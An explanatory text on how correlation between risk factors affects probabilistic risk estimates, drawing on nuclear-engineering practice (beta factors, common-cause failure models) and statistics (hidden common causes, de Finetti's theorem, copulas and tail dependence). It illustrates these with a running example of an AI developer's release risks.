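Nuclear engineers distinguish between the two kinds of dependence. One is between events, as when a flood disables several pumps in a power plant at once. The other is between estimates, as when engineers use the same records to estimate the failure rate of every pump of that type. If the records make the pumps look too reliable, all the estimates are too low, even if the pumps fail at unrelated times. In its 2009 guidance on uncertainty in risk assessment, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns that accounting for one of these dependencies does not necessarily account for the other, and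 that ignoring the shared estimates may make the calculated average risk too low. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) prepared the revised edition, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*.

Suppose two pumps each fail with the same unknown probability q, and their failures are independent given q. The probability that both fail is the average of q², which equals the square of the average of q plus the variance of q. If q is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, the probability that both fail is 0.0125. Squaring the average, 0.10, ignores the correlation and gives 0.01.

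The error grows quickly with the uncertainty. In a 2008 report accompanying the NRC guidance, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) describes uncertain failure rates with lognormal distributions, which are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. If the 95th percentile is three times the median, multiplying the average rates gives a result that is too low by a factor of 1.6 for two components that share a rate, and 3.8 for three. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the result is too low by a factor of about 7 for two components and more than 350 for three. People who estimate the risks of advanced AI often disagree by more than a factor of ten.

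Wilson and Hunt (2000) disputed the standard correction. They argued that engineers misunderstand what counts as correlated data, and that treating two components as correlated because their failure rates come from one distribution gives an overly conservative answer. They considered it more realistic, and still conservative, to assume no correlation. Whether the correction is needed depends largely on what the distribution describes. If all pumps have the same unknown failure rate, learning that one is unreliable is evidence about the others. But if the distribution describes known variation between pumps, each pump has its own rate, and learning that one is unreliable is little evidence about the others.

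More records would bring the estimates closer to the true probabilities and so reduce the dependence that comes from errors in the estimates, but a flood could still disable several pumps at once. Where there are no records, both kinds of dependence can be large.

### A chain of six steps

Dependence between estimates can distort a calculation even if the analyst has been careful about dependence between events. Suppose a harm requires six steps, and the analyst estimates the probability of each one given that the earlier steps have occurred. The analyst thinks each of these conditional probabilities is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.4, so the average for each step is 0.65.

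If the six values vary independently, the average product is 0.65⁶, or 0.075. If they vary together, so that all are 0.9 or all are 0.4, it is

(0.9⁶ + 0.4⁶) / 2 = (0.531 + 0.004) / 2 = 0.268

which is about 3.6 times higher. Almost all of this comes from the case in which every step is likely. That case has probability 1/2 if the values vary together, but only 1/64 if they vary independently.

Values might vary together because every step depends on the same open question, such as how capable AI systems will become. They also vary together if the uncertainty comes from disagreement between experts. If one expert says 0.9 at each of six steps and another says 0.4, averaging their answers at each step and then multiplying gives 0.075. Multiplying each expert's answers first and then averaging the two results gives 0.268. The second method is appropriate for someone who trusts the two experts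 equally and thinks that one of them is right about every step.

An analyst could also reach 0.268 with a single probability per step, by treating each completed step as evidence about the next. If the first step occurs, the case in which every step is likely becomes more probable, and the probability of the second step rises from 0.65 to 0.75. By the sixth step it has risen to 0.89. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.268. An analyst who uses 0.65 for all six steps assumes that the earlier steps occurred but doesn't update the later probabilities to reflect this.

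### Attempts multiplied by success

The same problem arises when a model multiplies quantities other than probabilities. Many estimates of expected harm multiply the number of attempts to cause harm by the probability that an attempt succeeds. Suppose there will be either 100 or 1,000 attempted attacks, and each will succeed with probability 0.01 or 0.10. The two values of each quantity are equally likely, so the averages are 550 attempts and a success probability of 0.055. The expected number of successes depends on how the values are paired:

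| How the two quantities vary | Calculation | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 550 × 0.055 | 30.25 |
| High with high | (100 × 0.01 + 1,000 × 0.10) / 2 | 50.5 |
| High with low | (100 × 0.10 + 1,000 × 0.01) / 2 | 10 |

The number of attempts and the success rate could be high together if better AI tools attracted more attackers and made each one more effective. A high number of attempts could go with a low success rate if most of the additional attackers were amateurs, or if frequent attacks led defenders to improve their security. An analyst who multiplies the averages assumes that these effects are absent or cancel out. The pairing also affects the range of outcomes. The expected number of successful attacks is either 1 or 100 if the high values go together, but 10 in both cases if the high value of one goes with the low value of the other.

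One formula covers this example and the earlier one with two events. Multiplying the averages of two quantities gives a result that is wrong by a factor of

1 + r × (standard deviation / average of the first) × (standard deviation / average of the second)

The ratio of standard deviation to average is 0.82 for both the attempts and the success probability, so perfect positive correlation gives a factor of 1.67 and perfect negative correlation gives 0.33. For an event with probability p, the ratio is √((1 − p)/p), which is 3 when p is 0.10 and about 10 when p is 0.01. A weak correlation between rare events can have a large effect because they vary so much relative to their average.

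### When the error is harmless

Correlation does not affect a sum of averages. In the running example, the expected number of failures per release is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30, whether or not the failures are independent. If each failure caused separate damage, correlation would not change the expected damage either, although it could make releases with several failures more or less common.

The error is small when the events are likely. If two events each have probability 0.90 and their correlation is 1/9, both occur with probability 0.82, compared with 0.81 under independence. The error is usually tolerable for any-of risks too, because it is modest and overstates the risk when dependence is positive. In the running example, the any-of estimate of 0.271 is at most 2.7 times too high, while the all-of estimate of 0.001 could be 100 times too low.

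Ignoring correlation may also matter little if only a small part of the estimate comes from multiplying related quantities. EPRI reports that in several sample models of nuclear plants, accounting for dependence between estimates raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10%. Few of the important accident sequences in such models require several failures whose probabilities come from the same data. But EPRI warns of exceptions, such as accidents in which several valves must rupture at once. AI risk models that describe harm as a series of failed safeguards are more like these exceptions than like the plant models as a whole.

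Finally, an error matters only if correcting it could change a decision. Raising the running example's estimate from 0.1% to 2% would lead a regulator to intervene if its threshold for the probability of harm were 1%, but not if it were 5%.

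## How does a hidden common cause represent correlation?

An analyst who suspects that several risk factors share a cause can add that cause to the network, even if nobody can observe it. In the running example, the cause could be pressure to release quickly, perhaps because a competitor is about to launch. This pressure becomes a new variable with an arrow to each of the three factors. The factors are still independent given their parents, but they now share a parent, so they are correlated whenever its state is unknown.

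### Choosing the tables

The new variable needs one probability, and each factor now needs two, one for releases under strong pressure and one for all other releases. Suppose pressure is strong in 20% of releases, and each factor then has a probability of 0.30. The analyst has no reason to change the marginal probability of 0.10, so the remaining number, b, follows from it:

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × b = 0.10

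This gives b = 0.05. The equation can also expose inconsistent answers. If an expert put the probability under strong pressure at 0.60, those releases alone would contribute 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12, which is more than the marginal probability.

To find a joint probability, the analyst multiplies within each state of the hidden cause and then averages over the states:

P(two given factors) = 0.2 × 0.30² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.018 + 0.002 = 0.02

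P(all three) = 0.2 × 0.30³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 0.0054 + 0.0001 = 0.0055

P(none) = 0.2 × 0.70³ + 0.8 × 0.95³ = 0.0686 + 0.6859 = 0.7545

The probability of at least one factor is therefore 0.2455. Compared with the independent network, the all-of risk is 5.5 times as high and the any-of risk is about 9% lower.

The independent estimate understates the all-of risk by a larger ratio as the number of factors grows. Each factor is three times as likely as usual under strong pressure and half as likely otherwise, so for n factors the all-of risk is 0.2 × 3ⁿ + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ times the independent estimate. This ratio is 2 for two factors, 5.5 for three, about 16 for four and about 49 for five. After the first few, each additional factor roughly triples the ratio.

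A hidden common cause adds few parameters to a model. With twenty factors, it makes all 190 pairs dependent while raising the number of parameters from 20, for independent factors, to 41.

### What one failure reveals about the others

Since nobody observes the pressure, each failure is evidence about it. If the tests miss a dangerous capability, Bayes's rule raises the probability of strong pressure from 0.20 to 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60. The probability that the safeguards fail then rises from 0.10 to

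0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.20

If the safeguards fail, the probability of strong pressure rises again, to 0.90, and the probability of a late response becomes 0.275. Multiplying the three successive probabilities, 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.275, again gives 0.0055.

If the tests miss nothing, strong pressure becomes slightly less likely, at 0.16, which lowers the probability of a safeguard failure to 0.089. But if the analyst already knows that pressure was strong, the probability of a safeguard failure is 0.30 whatever the test results are.

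### Where the correlation comes from

The covariance of two events is their joint probability minus the product of their marginal probabilities. Let p(h) and q(h) be the probabilities of the two events when the hidden cause is in state h. Within each state the events are independent, so their joint probability there is p(h) × q(h). Averaging over the states gives

covariance = average of p(h)q(h) − average of p(h) × average of q(h)

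The right-hand side is the covariance of p(h) and q(h), so the two events are correlated to the extent that their probabilities rise and fall together as the hidden cause changes.

If both events have the same probability p(h) given the hidden cause, this covariance is the variance of p(h). In the running example, p(h) is 0.20 above its average with probability 0.2 and 0.05 below it with probability 0.8, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.01. Dividing by the variance of each event, 0.10 × 0.90, gives a correlation of 1/9.

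The covariance is negative if the cause makes one event more likely and the other less likely. Suppose a rushed release puts the incident team on alert, so that a late response has a probability of 0.02 under strong pressure and 0.12 otherwise. The marginal probability of a late response is still 0.10. But a missed capability and a late response coincide with probability 0.006, and all three factors coincide with probability 0.0006. Both probabilities are lower than they would be if the factors were independent.

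### The choice of states

Every hidden cause in this table gives each factor a marginal probability of 0.10 and each pair a joint probability of 0.02, so these probabilities do not determine how often pressure is strong or how much it affects the factors.

| Probability of strong pressure | Each factor, under strong pressure | Each factor, otherwise | All three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0040 |
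| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.0055 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.067 | 0.0067 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.086 | 0.0109 |

A rare but severe cause produces a higher all-of risk than a common but mild one. In the most extreme case, the cause occurs in about 1.2% of releases and makes every factor certain, giving an all-of risk of 0.0129. If the hidden cause affects all three factors equally, the all-of risk stays between 0.0040 and 0.0129, however many states the cause has.

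Pressure could also vary continuously, as in the one-factor Gaussian model, where the hidden cause has a bell-shaped distribution. Another common choice is a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, for the shared probability p(h). The beta distribution that matches the same marginal and pairwise probabilities gives an all-of risk of 0.0056, almost the same as the two-state model with 20% pressure. With five factors, however, the beta model gives 0.00077 and the two-state model gives 0.00049. The choice of states therefore matters more when harm requires many failures, which is also when experts are least able to check it.

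### Common shocks and the beta factor

A hidden cause may decide several outcomes at once, instead of making each more likely. Suppose that in one release out of nine, a single manager takes over the tests, the safeguards and the incident response, and either handles all three well or neglects all three. The probability of neglect is 0.10. In the other eight-ninths of releases, separate teams do the work and their failures are independent, each with probability 0.10. Then

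P(two given factors) = 1/9 × 0.10 + 8/9 × 0.01 = 0.02

P(all three) = 1/9 × 0.10 + 8/9 × 0.001 = 0.012

The marginal and pairwise probabilities are the same as with release pressure, but all three factors now occur together more than twice as often.

| Number of factors that occur | Independent | Release pressure | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729 | 0.7545 | 0.748 |
| Exactly one | 0.243 | 0.1965 | 0.216 |
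| Exactly two | 0.027 | 0.0435 | 0.024 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.0055 | 0.012 |

Under the pressure model, each added safeguard multiplies the all-of risk by about 0.30. Under the shock model, adding safeguards can never reduce the risk below 1/90, or 1.1%, as long as the manager is also responsible for each new one.

Nuclear engineers have modelled such shocks since the 1970s, when Karl Fleming introduced the beta factor. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) describes it as the fraction of a component's failure rate due to events that disable the whole group. In the manager example it is 1/9, because the shared event causes one-ninth of the failures of each kind. Typical values are 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher for components that share an environment, a design or maintenance. According to Lagos and Ávila, the beta factor is still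 the default model of common cause failure in industrial standards such as IEC 61508.

Engineers rarely have enough failures on record to measure a beta factor, so some estimate it from a checklist. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) applies one such method to digital control systems in nuclear plants. An assessor grades the system in eight categories, adds up the corresponding scores and divides the total by 51,000 to get the beta factor. A system with the worst grade in every category gets 0.3, and one with the best grade in every category gets 0.001. A similar checklist for AI developers would be easy to write, but nobody has the failure records needed to calibrate its scores.

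The beta-factor model has only two kinds of failure, those of single components and those of the whole group. In 1967 Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin proposed a more general model, in which every group of components has its own shocks, arriving at random at a constant rate. Three components have seven such groups: three single components, three pairs and all three together. Shocks to pairs can change the probability that all three fail together. Suppose the tests and the safeguards share a budget, the safeguards and the incident response share a supplier, and the response and the tests share staff. Each shared resource fails in 1.2% of releases, causing both of the components that depend on it to fail, and each component also has a 7.8% chance of failing for its own reasons. The marginal and pairwise probabilities are again 0.10 and 0.02, but the probability that all three fail together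 is now 0.0037.

In the binomial failure rate model, a shock disables each working component independently with a fixed probability. Lagos and Ávila compared this model with the beta-factor model and four others for systems with 30 components, setting the dependence between each pair of components to be the same in all six. When each pair had a beta factor of 20%, an average of 1.24 components failed together at the first failure in the beta-factor model, compared with 6.0 in the binomial model.

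The ranking reverses for an all-of risk. At these settings, about one in 121 first failures disables all thirty components in the beta-factor model. In the binomial model, the chance that a shock disables all thirty is 0.2³⁰, or about one in 10²¹. Besides the dependence between pairs, an analyst therefore needs to know how many failures it takes to cause harm and whether one event could cause them all.

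The alpha-factor model describes the size of these groups directly. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) defines the alpha factor for j components as the fraction of failures that involve exactly j of them. Among releases with at least one failure in the running example, all three factors occur in 2.2% under the pressure model and 4.8% under the shock model. The paper recommends the alpha-factor model because it separates a component's total failure rate, on which engineers usually have plenty of data, from the alpha factors, on which they have very little.

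Failures with a common cause need not happen at the same moment. The NRC's definition, quoted in *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024), requires a single shared cause, a coupling mechanism by which it affects several components, and failures close enough in time to put the safety function in doubt. The paper extends the binomial model to failures one after another. The three factors in the running example are also staggered, because the tests take place before release, the safeguards operate after it, and the response follows an incident.

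### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Developers of safety-critical software sometimes have separate teams write programs for the same task and then have the programs vote on the answer, hoping that the teams will make different mistakes. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985) why such programs can fail together even if the teams never communicate.

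In their model, each input has a difficulty, defined as the probability that a newly written program would fail on it. The teams work independently, so for any particular input their programs fail independently. But difficulty varies between inputs, and the user doesn't know in advance which inputs are hard. Difficulty therefore acts as a hidden common cause. By the covariance formula, the probability that two programs fail on the same randomly chosen input is

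(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The probability that programs fail together equals the independent value only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs each have a 10% chance of making any given program fail, and the rest never cause failures. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on one input in 10,000, which is 100 times the independent estimate of one in a million. For three programs, the independent estimate would be 10,000 times too low.

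The prediction agrees with the experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which separately written programs failed together much more often than independence would imply. The size of the effect for any given task depends on how much difficulty varies, which the model does not specify.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each input has a separate difficulty for each method. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance between these difficulties, which can be negative. Programs written with sufficiently different methods could therefore fail together less often than if their failures were independent. A developer of AI safeguards would benefit more from using a different method for the second safeguard than from assigning it to a separate team.

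### De Finetti's theorem

A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, from around 1930, gives a general reason to use hidden causes. It concerns exchangeable events, for which the probability of any pattern depends only on how many occur, not on which ones. An analyst might treat failures of a developer's future releases as exchangeable if she has no reason to think any particular release more likely to go wrong.

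De Finetti proved that if an infinite sequence of yes-or-no events is exchangeable, its probabilities are the same as if someone had drawn a number q at random and then made each event occur independently with probability q. For any n of the events, the probability that a given k of them occur and the others don't is

average of qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the average is over the distribution of q. This q is a hidden common cause, and it equals the long-run frequency of the event. The two pumps with the same unknown failure rate are an example.

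The theorem can fail for a finite number of events. Suppose someone draws both balls from a bag containing one red and one white. The draws are exchangeable, but they can never both be red. If there were a q, its average would be 1/2, so the probability of two reds, which is the average of q², would be at least 1/4. Suppes, de Barros and Oas show in *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* that, for two exchangeable events, a hidden cause that affects both equally and makes them independent exists if and only if their correlation is not negative.

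The three factors in the running example are exchangeable only because they are given equal probabilities. An expert who knew more about tests, safeguards and incident response would probably give them different probabilities. De Finetti's theorem gives a better reason to treat repeated cases of the same failure as depending on one unknown rate than to treat these three different factors that way.

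### A hidden variable always exists

There is always a hidden variable that makes the factors conditionally independent, if it is allowed to affect them unequally. Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proved this in a 1981 paper, according to *On Joint Distributions, Counterfactual Values, and Hidden Variables in Relation to Contextuality* (2018). In Suppes and colleagues' version, such a hidden variable exists for a set of variables if and only if the variables have a joint distribution.

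The proof gives the hidden variable one state for every possible combination of outcomes. The three factors have eight combinations, so the hidden variable has eight states. One of them is "the tests miss a capability, the safeguards fail and the response is on time", which has probability 0.0145 in the pressure model. In this state, the first two factors have probability 1 and the third has probability 0. The factors are trivially independent given the state, because it fixes all three outcomes. Suppes and colleagues describe their construction as purely mathematical, without physical content.

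Adding a hidden variable that removes a correlation therefore gives no evidence that a common cause exists. The variable could stand for release pressure, poor management or merely a list of the outcomes, and the joint probabilities would be the same. In Sober's example, conditioning on the year removed the correlation, although the year was not a plausible cause. *Distinguishing Causality Principles* (2012) points out that Reichenbach's formal definition never requires a common cause to influence its effects, and calls this the deepest problem with his principle.

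The condition about a joint distribution is not always met. For example, three fair coins can't be linked so that every pair disagrees 75% of the time. At most two of the three pairs can disagree on any toss, so the average rate of disagreement can't exceed 2/3. An expert who judges risk factors in pairs can also give inconsistent answers. If she says that the tests and the safeguards fail together with probability 0.09, and so do the safeguards and the response, then the tests and the response must fail together with probability at least 0.08. If she puts this at 0.02, no hidden cause can reproduce her answers, and she has to revise one of them.

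### What data could recover

A model is identifiable if knowing exactly how often every combination of factors occurs would determine all its parameters. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) studied when this holds for models whose variables are independent given a hidden class.

Data on two factors alone cannot determine the parameters of a hidden cause. The joint distribution of two binary factors has three free parameters, but a model with a two-state hidden cause requires five, one for the cause and two for each factor. Every row of the table of pressure levels above would fit the data equally well.

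With three factors, the joint distribution and the two-state model both have seven free numbers. A theorem by Joseph Kruskal then guarantees that only one set of numbers fits, apart from swapping the labels of the states, provided that every factor's probability differs between the two states. An analyst with perfect data from the running example could discover that 20% of releases belong to a group in which each factor has probability 0.30, but not that pressure distinguishes this group.

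A hidden cause with more states requires more observed factors. Allman and colleagues show that five yes-or-no variables are enough to determine the model for three or four states, and seven for up to eight states, except at special parameter values that have probability zero of arising by chance. Counting free parameters can mislead. With three states and four yes-or-no variables, infinitely many versions of the model fit the same data, even though the model has 14 free parameters and the joint distribution has 15. If a model has several hidden causes, each may need its own set of observed effects. *Blessing of Dependence* (2022) proves one such result for models in which every hidden variable has three observed children.

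The early conditions for yes-or-no variables, which *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (2021) traces back to 1956, give only a weaker guarantee, local identifiability. They ensure that no slightly different set of numbers fits equally well, but a very different set might.

These results also assume that the analyst knows how many states the hidden cause has. In the manager example it has three: the manager neglects everything, the manager handles everything well, or separate teams do the work. But a cause with two states can reproduce the probability of every combination of the three factors exactly, so data on those factors can't distinguish the two models. One of the two states occurs in 1.5% of releases and gives each factor a probability of 0.912, compared with 0.088 in the other state. If harm required five factors, the risk would be 0.0111 under the manager model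 and 0.0094 under the two-state model. For ten factors, the figures would be 0.0111 and 0.0060.

An analyst would also need records of thousands of comparable releases to tell an all-of risk of 0.0055 from one of 0.0040. For AI risks, the probabilities in a hidden-cause model will therefore usually come from judgement, and an analyst should try several rows of the table instead of relying on one.

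Data can sometimes show that a single cause must lie behind all the factors. In the *Proceedings of the 13th Workshop on Uncertainty Processing* (2025), Nihat Ay and Leon Sierau use a theorem that Ay had proved with Bastian Steudel. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the separate entropies of three factors add up to more than twice the entropy of their joint distribution, some variable influences all three, though it may be one of the factors. If the three factors always occurred together, the difference would be 1.41 − 2 × 0.47 = 0.47, so they would need a shared cause. In the pressure model, the difference is 1.41 − 2 × 1.39, which is negative, so the theorem doesn't show whether they have one. Correlations as weak as those in the running example could come from three separate causes, as with the shared budget, supplier and staff.

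### Acting on a named cause

If the hidden cause is real, a decision-maker can try to change it. In the pressure model, 98% of the cases in which all three factors occur involve strong pressure (0.0054 out of 0.0055). Suppose the developer improves its procedures so that none of the factors ever occurs in a release without strong pressure. Each marginal probability falls from 0.10 to 0.06, and an analyst who assumed independence would conclude that the all-of risk had fallen by 78%, when it had fallen by only 2%. Halving the frequency of strong pressure, from 20% to 10%, would nearly halve the risk, to 0.0028.

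This calculation is valid only if pressure is a cause of the failures, as Dawid's warning about the two readings of a graph implies. The hidden variable's name must also refer to something specific. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* suggests "AI research culture" as a hidden cause that could explain a correlation between progress in AI capabilities and investment in safety. Adding such a variable can correct the joint probabilities, but it is hard to say what its states are or how a regulator would change them.

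A specific hidden cause, such as time pressure, can later be measured. A developer could record deadlines and working hours for each release, and an analyst could then check whether the risk factors are still correlated among releases with similar pressure. If they are, pressure does not fully explain the correlation.

This check has to be done separately for each level of pressure. *Do Reichenbachian Common Cause Systems of Arbitrary Finite Size Exist?* (2017) points out that departures from independence in different states can cancel. Suppose missed capabilities and safeguard failures coincide in 9.8% of releases under strong pressure, where independence would give 9%, and in 0.05% of other releases, where it would give 0.25%. They still coincide in 2% of all releases, as the pressure model predicts, although they are not independent at either level of pressure.

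## How does a copula add dependence without changing the individual probabilities?

An analyst who adds a hidden common cause has to recalculate each factor's table to keep that factor's marginal probability the same. A copula makes this step unnecessary. It is a joint distribution of variables that are each uniform between 0 and 1, and it can join any set of marginal distributions without altering them. In the running example, each of the three factors keeps its probability of 0.10 whichever copula the analyst chooses, and the choice affects only the probabilities of their combinations.

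### Sklar's theorem

Copulas work with percentiles. Suppose a company records how many days it spends testing each release. A release that took longer to test than 80% of the others has a percentile of 0.80. The percentiles are uniform however unevenly the days are distributed, because a tenth of releases always lie in the lowest tenth, another tenth in the next, and so on. In symbols, let F(x) be the probability that a variable X is at most x. If F is continuous and increasing, then for any u between 0 and 1

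P(F(X) ≤ u) = P(X ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u

which is what it means for F(X) to be uniform.

Converting every variable to its percentile removes all information about the marginals, and the joint distribution that remains is the copula. The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution can be taken apart in this way. Webb (2013), in *Inference, Sampling, and Learning in Copula Cumulative Distribution Networks*, states the theorem in two directions:

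- For any joint distribution F with marginals F1, …, Fn, there is a copula C such that F(x1, …, xn) = C(F1(x1), …, Fn(xn)). If the marginals are all continuous, there is only one such copula.
- For any copula C and any marginals F1, …, Fn, the same formula defines a valid joint distribution with exactly those marginals.

The second direction is the useful one for risk models, because it lets an analyst take the marginals from one source and the dependence from another.

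To apply a copula to yes-or-no factors, the analyst gives each factor a uniform percentile and treats the factor as occurring when that percentile is at most 0.10. Each factor then has probability 0.10 under every copula, and two factors occur together with probability C(0.10, 0.10). If the percentiles are independent, this joint probability is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. If the percentiles are always equal, it is 0.10, because neither factor occurs without the other. The value of 0.02 used so far lies between these cases.

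Sklar's theorem shows that marginals and dependence are mathematically separate, but a real-world change to one may also change the other. For example, a company that hires more testers may miss fewer capabilities, and the remaining misses may also be less strongly associated with safeguard failures.

### The Gaussian copula, step by step

The most widely used copula takes its dependence from the multivariate normal distribution. It is easiest to understand as a procedure for generating random cases:

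1. Draw one number per factor from standard normal distributions (bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that have the chosen correlations with one another.
2. Convert each number to its percentile with the function Φ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z.
3. Convert each percentile to a value of the wanted marginal.

For a yes-or-no factor, the third step only checks whether the percentile is at most 0.10. For a quantity such as a financial loss, it looks up the loss at that percentile. Shah and Steinhardt use this step to turn normal draws into draws from many other distributions while keeping their dependence.

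Suppose the first step produces −1.50 for the tests, −0.40 for the safeguards and −1.35 for the response. The second step converts these to 0.067, 0.345 and 0.089. In this simulated release, the tests therefore miss a capability and the response comes too late, but the safeguards hold. Repeating the procedure many times gives the joint distribution, for which there is also a formula:

C(u1, …, un) = Φ_Σ(Φ⁻¹(u1), …, Φ⁻¹(un))

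Here Φ_Σ is the joint distribution function of normal variables with the correlation matrix Σ.

Suppose three factors each have probability 0.1. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of about 0.265 between every two factors keeps these probabilities the same and gives each pair a joint probability of 0.02. All three then occur together with probability 0.0059, compared with 0.001 under independence. At least one occurs with probability 0.246, compared with 0.271 under independence.

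The correlation of 0.265 is between the normal variables. The correlation between the factors is still 1/9, or 0.11, because recording only whether each normal variable falls below a threshold discards most of the information about how the normal variables vary together. An analyst who mistakenly entered 0.11 as the normal correlation would get a joint probability of 0.014 for each pair, instead of 0.02.

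The Gaussian copula can have a different correlation for every pair of factors, but twenty factors then need 190 correlations, which must be consistent with one another. For example, if the tests have a normal correlation of 0.9 with both the safeguards and the response, the safeguards and the response must have a normal correlation of at least 0.62 with each other.

### The same model as a hidden common cause

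When every pair has the same positive correlation ρ, the first step of the procedure can build the normal variables from a shared part and separate parts:

Zᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ

M is one standard normal draw that affects every factor, and each Eᵢ is an independent draw that affects only factor i. Statisticians call this the one-factor Gaussian copula. Once M is known, the factors are independent, and each occurs with probability

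p(M) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(0.10) − √ρ × M) / √(1 − ρ))

M is therefore a hidden common cause, like the release pressure in the previous section, but it takes continuous values instead of two states. With ρ = 0.265, each factor's probability p(M) is 0.067 when M is average, 0.19 when M is one standard deviation worse, 0.38 at two and 0.62 at three. Averaging p(M)³ over all values of M again gives 0.0059, close to the 0.0055 from the two-state release pressure.

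The copula uses one number to describe the dependence, while the two-state model uses two. The analyst also doesn't have to say what M is, which avoids naming a cause that may not exist. But unlike a model with a named cause, the copula can't be used to estimate how much the risk would fall if the company stopped rushing its releases.

The equivalence holds only for some patterns of correlation. For example, no single shared variable of this kind can make all three normal correlations negative, but a Gaussian copula can represent that pattern.

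### Different copulas, the same data

Sklar's theorem guarantees a unique copula only for continuous marginals. *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data* (Genest and Neslehova, 2007) examines the discrete case. For two yes-or-no variables, the joint distribution determines the copula's value at only one point inside the unit square. In the running example, the copula must equal 0.02 at (0.10, 0.10). Every copula that meets this condition gives the same probabilities for the two factors, so no amount of data on whether the factors occur can distinguish between these copulas.

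Genest and Neslehova measured how much these copulas can differ by using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from −1 to 1. Tau is the probability that two random cases have the same order on both variables, minus the probability that they have opposite orders. For two yes-or-no variables, the compatible values of tau always span at least 1. For the running example, their formula gives a range from −0.93 to 0.97. The underlying percentiles could thus have almost perfect negative or almost perfect positive dependence, even though the two failures coincide equally often in both cases.

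In one peculiar example, two fair coins are independent even though their copula is an equal mixture of perfect positive and perfect negative dependence. The coins' joint distribution depends on the copula only at the point (1/2, 1/2), where the two halves of the mixture average to 1/4, the same value as under independence.

Copulas can still be useful for such data. The resulting joint distributions are valid, inherit common forms of positive dependence from the copula, and are convenient for simulations and for testing how robust a result is, but it is a mistake to treat the fitted copula as a discovery about the world.

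Trivedi and Zimmer (2017), in *A Note on Identification of Bivariate Copulas for Discrete Count Data*, confirmed the problem with simulations but found that it diminishes when explanatory variables add variation to the outcomes. Suppose system size is such a variable, and missed capabilities and safeguard failures each have probability 0.05 for small systems and 0.30 for large ones. If the same copula applies to both kinds of system, we can estimate its value at two points instead of one from how often the two failures coincide in each kind.

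If a model contains only two factors with fixed individual probabilities, the choice of copula makes no difference once the probability that both occur is set. The choice matters when harm requires a third factor, or when someone later revises the individual probabilities and leaves the copula unchanged.

### Tail dependence

Copula families differ most in how strongly they link extreme values. Tail dependence is the probability that one variable is beyond a given percentile if another is, in the limit as that percentile becomes more extreme. *Probabilistic modelling of atmosphere-surface coupling with a copula Bayesian network* (Mack, Kähnert and Pirk, 2025) defines it separately for high and low values, because the two can differ.

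Unless its correlation is 1, the Gaussian copula has no upper or lower tail dependence, so sufficiently extreme values are almost independent even when the correlation is strong.

The t copula starts from the same correlated normal variables but divides all of them by one shared random number. When this number is small, every variable becomes extreme at once. This happens more often when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is lower. Because the variables share this number, they are dependent even when their correlation is zero. For example, with four degrees of freedom and zero correlation, two factors that each have probability 0.10 occur together with probability 0.016, compared with 0.01 if they were independent.

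The Clayton copula is C(u, v) = (u^−θ + v^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ), where θ is positive. Its tail dependence is 2^(−1/θ) for low values and zero for high ones. When both percentiles equal u, the Gumbel copula is C(u, u) = u^k, where k lies between 1 (perfect dependence) and 2 (independence). Its tail dependence is 2 − k for high values and zero for low ones.

Each copula in the table below is set so that two factors, each with probability 0.10, occur together with probability 0.02. The copula then stays fixed as the factors become rarer. For the Gumbel copula, a factor occurs when its percentile is above 0.90, so that failures fall in the upper tail, where this copula has tail dependence.

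| Copula | Second factor given the first, if each has probability 0.10 | If each has 0.01 | If each has 0.001 | Tail dependence | All three, if each has 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0010 |
| Gaussian | 0.20 | 0.047 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.0059 |
| Clayton | 0.20 | 0.086 | 0.053 | 0.024 | 0.0058 |
| t, four degrees of freedom | 0.20 | 0.123 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.0056 |
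| Gumbel | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.117 | 0.116 | 0.0098 |

The analyst set all four copulas to match in the second column. But when each factor has probability 0.001, the first failure makes the second about 12 times as likely as usual under the Gaussian copula and about 117 times as likely under the Gumbel copula. If an analyst calibrates a copula on common failures and then applies it to rare ones, the result therefore depends heavily on the choice of copula family.

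A copula with more tail dependence between pairs can give a lower all-of risk. The t copula has much more tail dependence than the Gaussian, but gives a slightly lower probability that all three factors occur. The Gumbel copula gives a much higher probability, 0.0098, but this falls to 0.0048 if the analyst reverses the copula so that failures lie in the tail without dependence. The differences between copulas grow as the factors become rarer. If each factor had probability 0.01, the probability that all three occur would be 0.00005 under the Gaussian copula and 0.00079 under the Gumbel copula, about 16 times as high.

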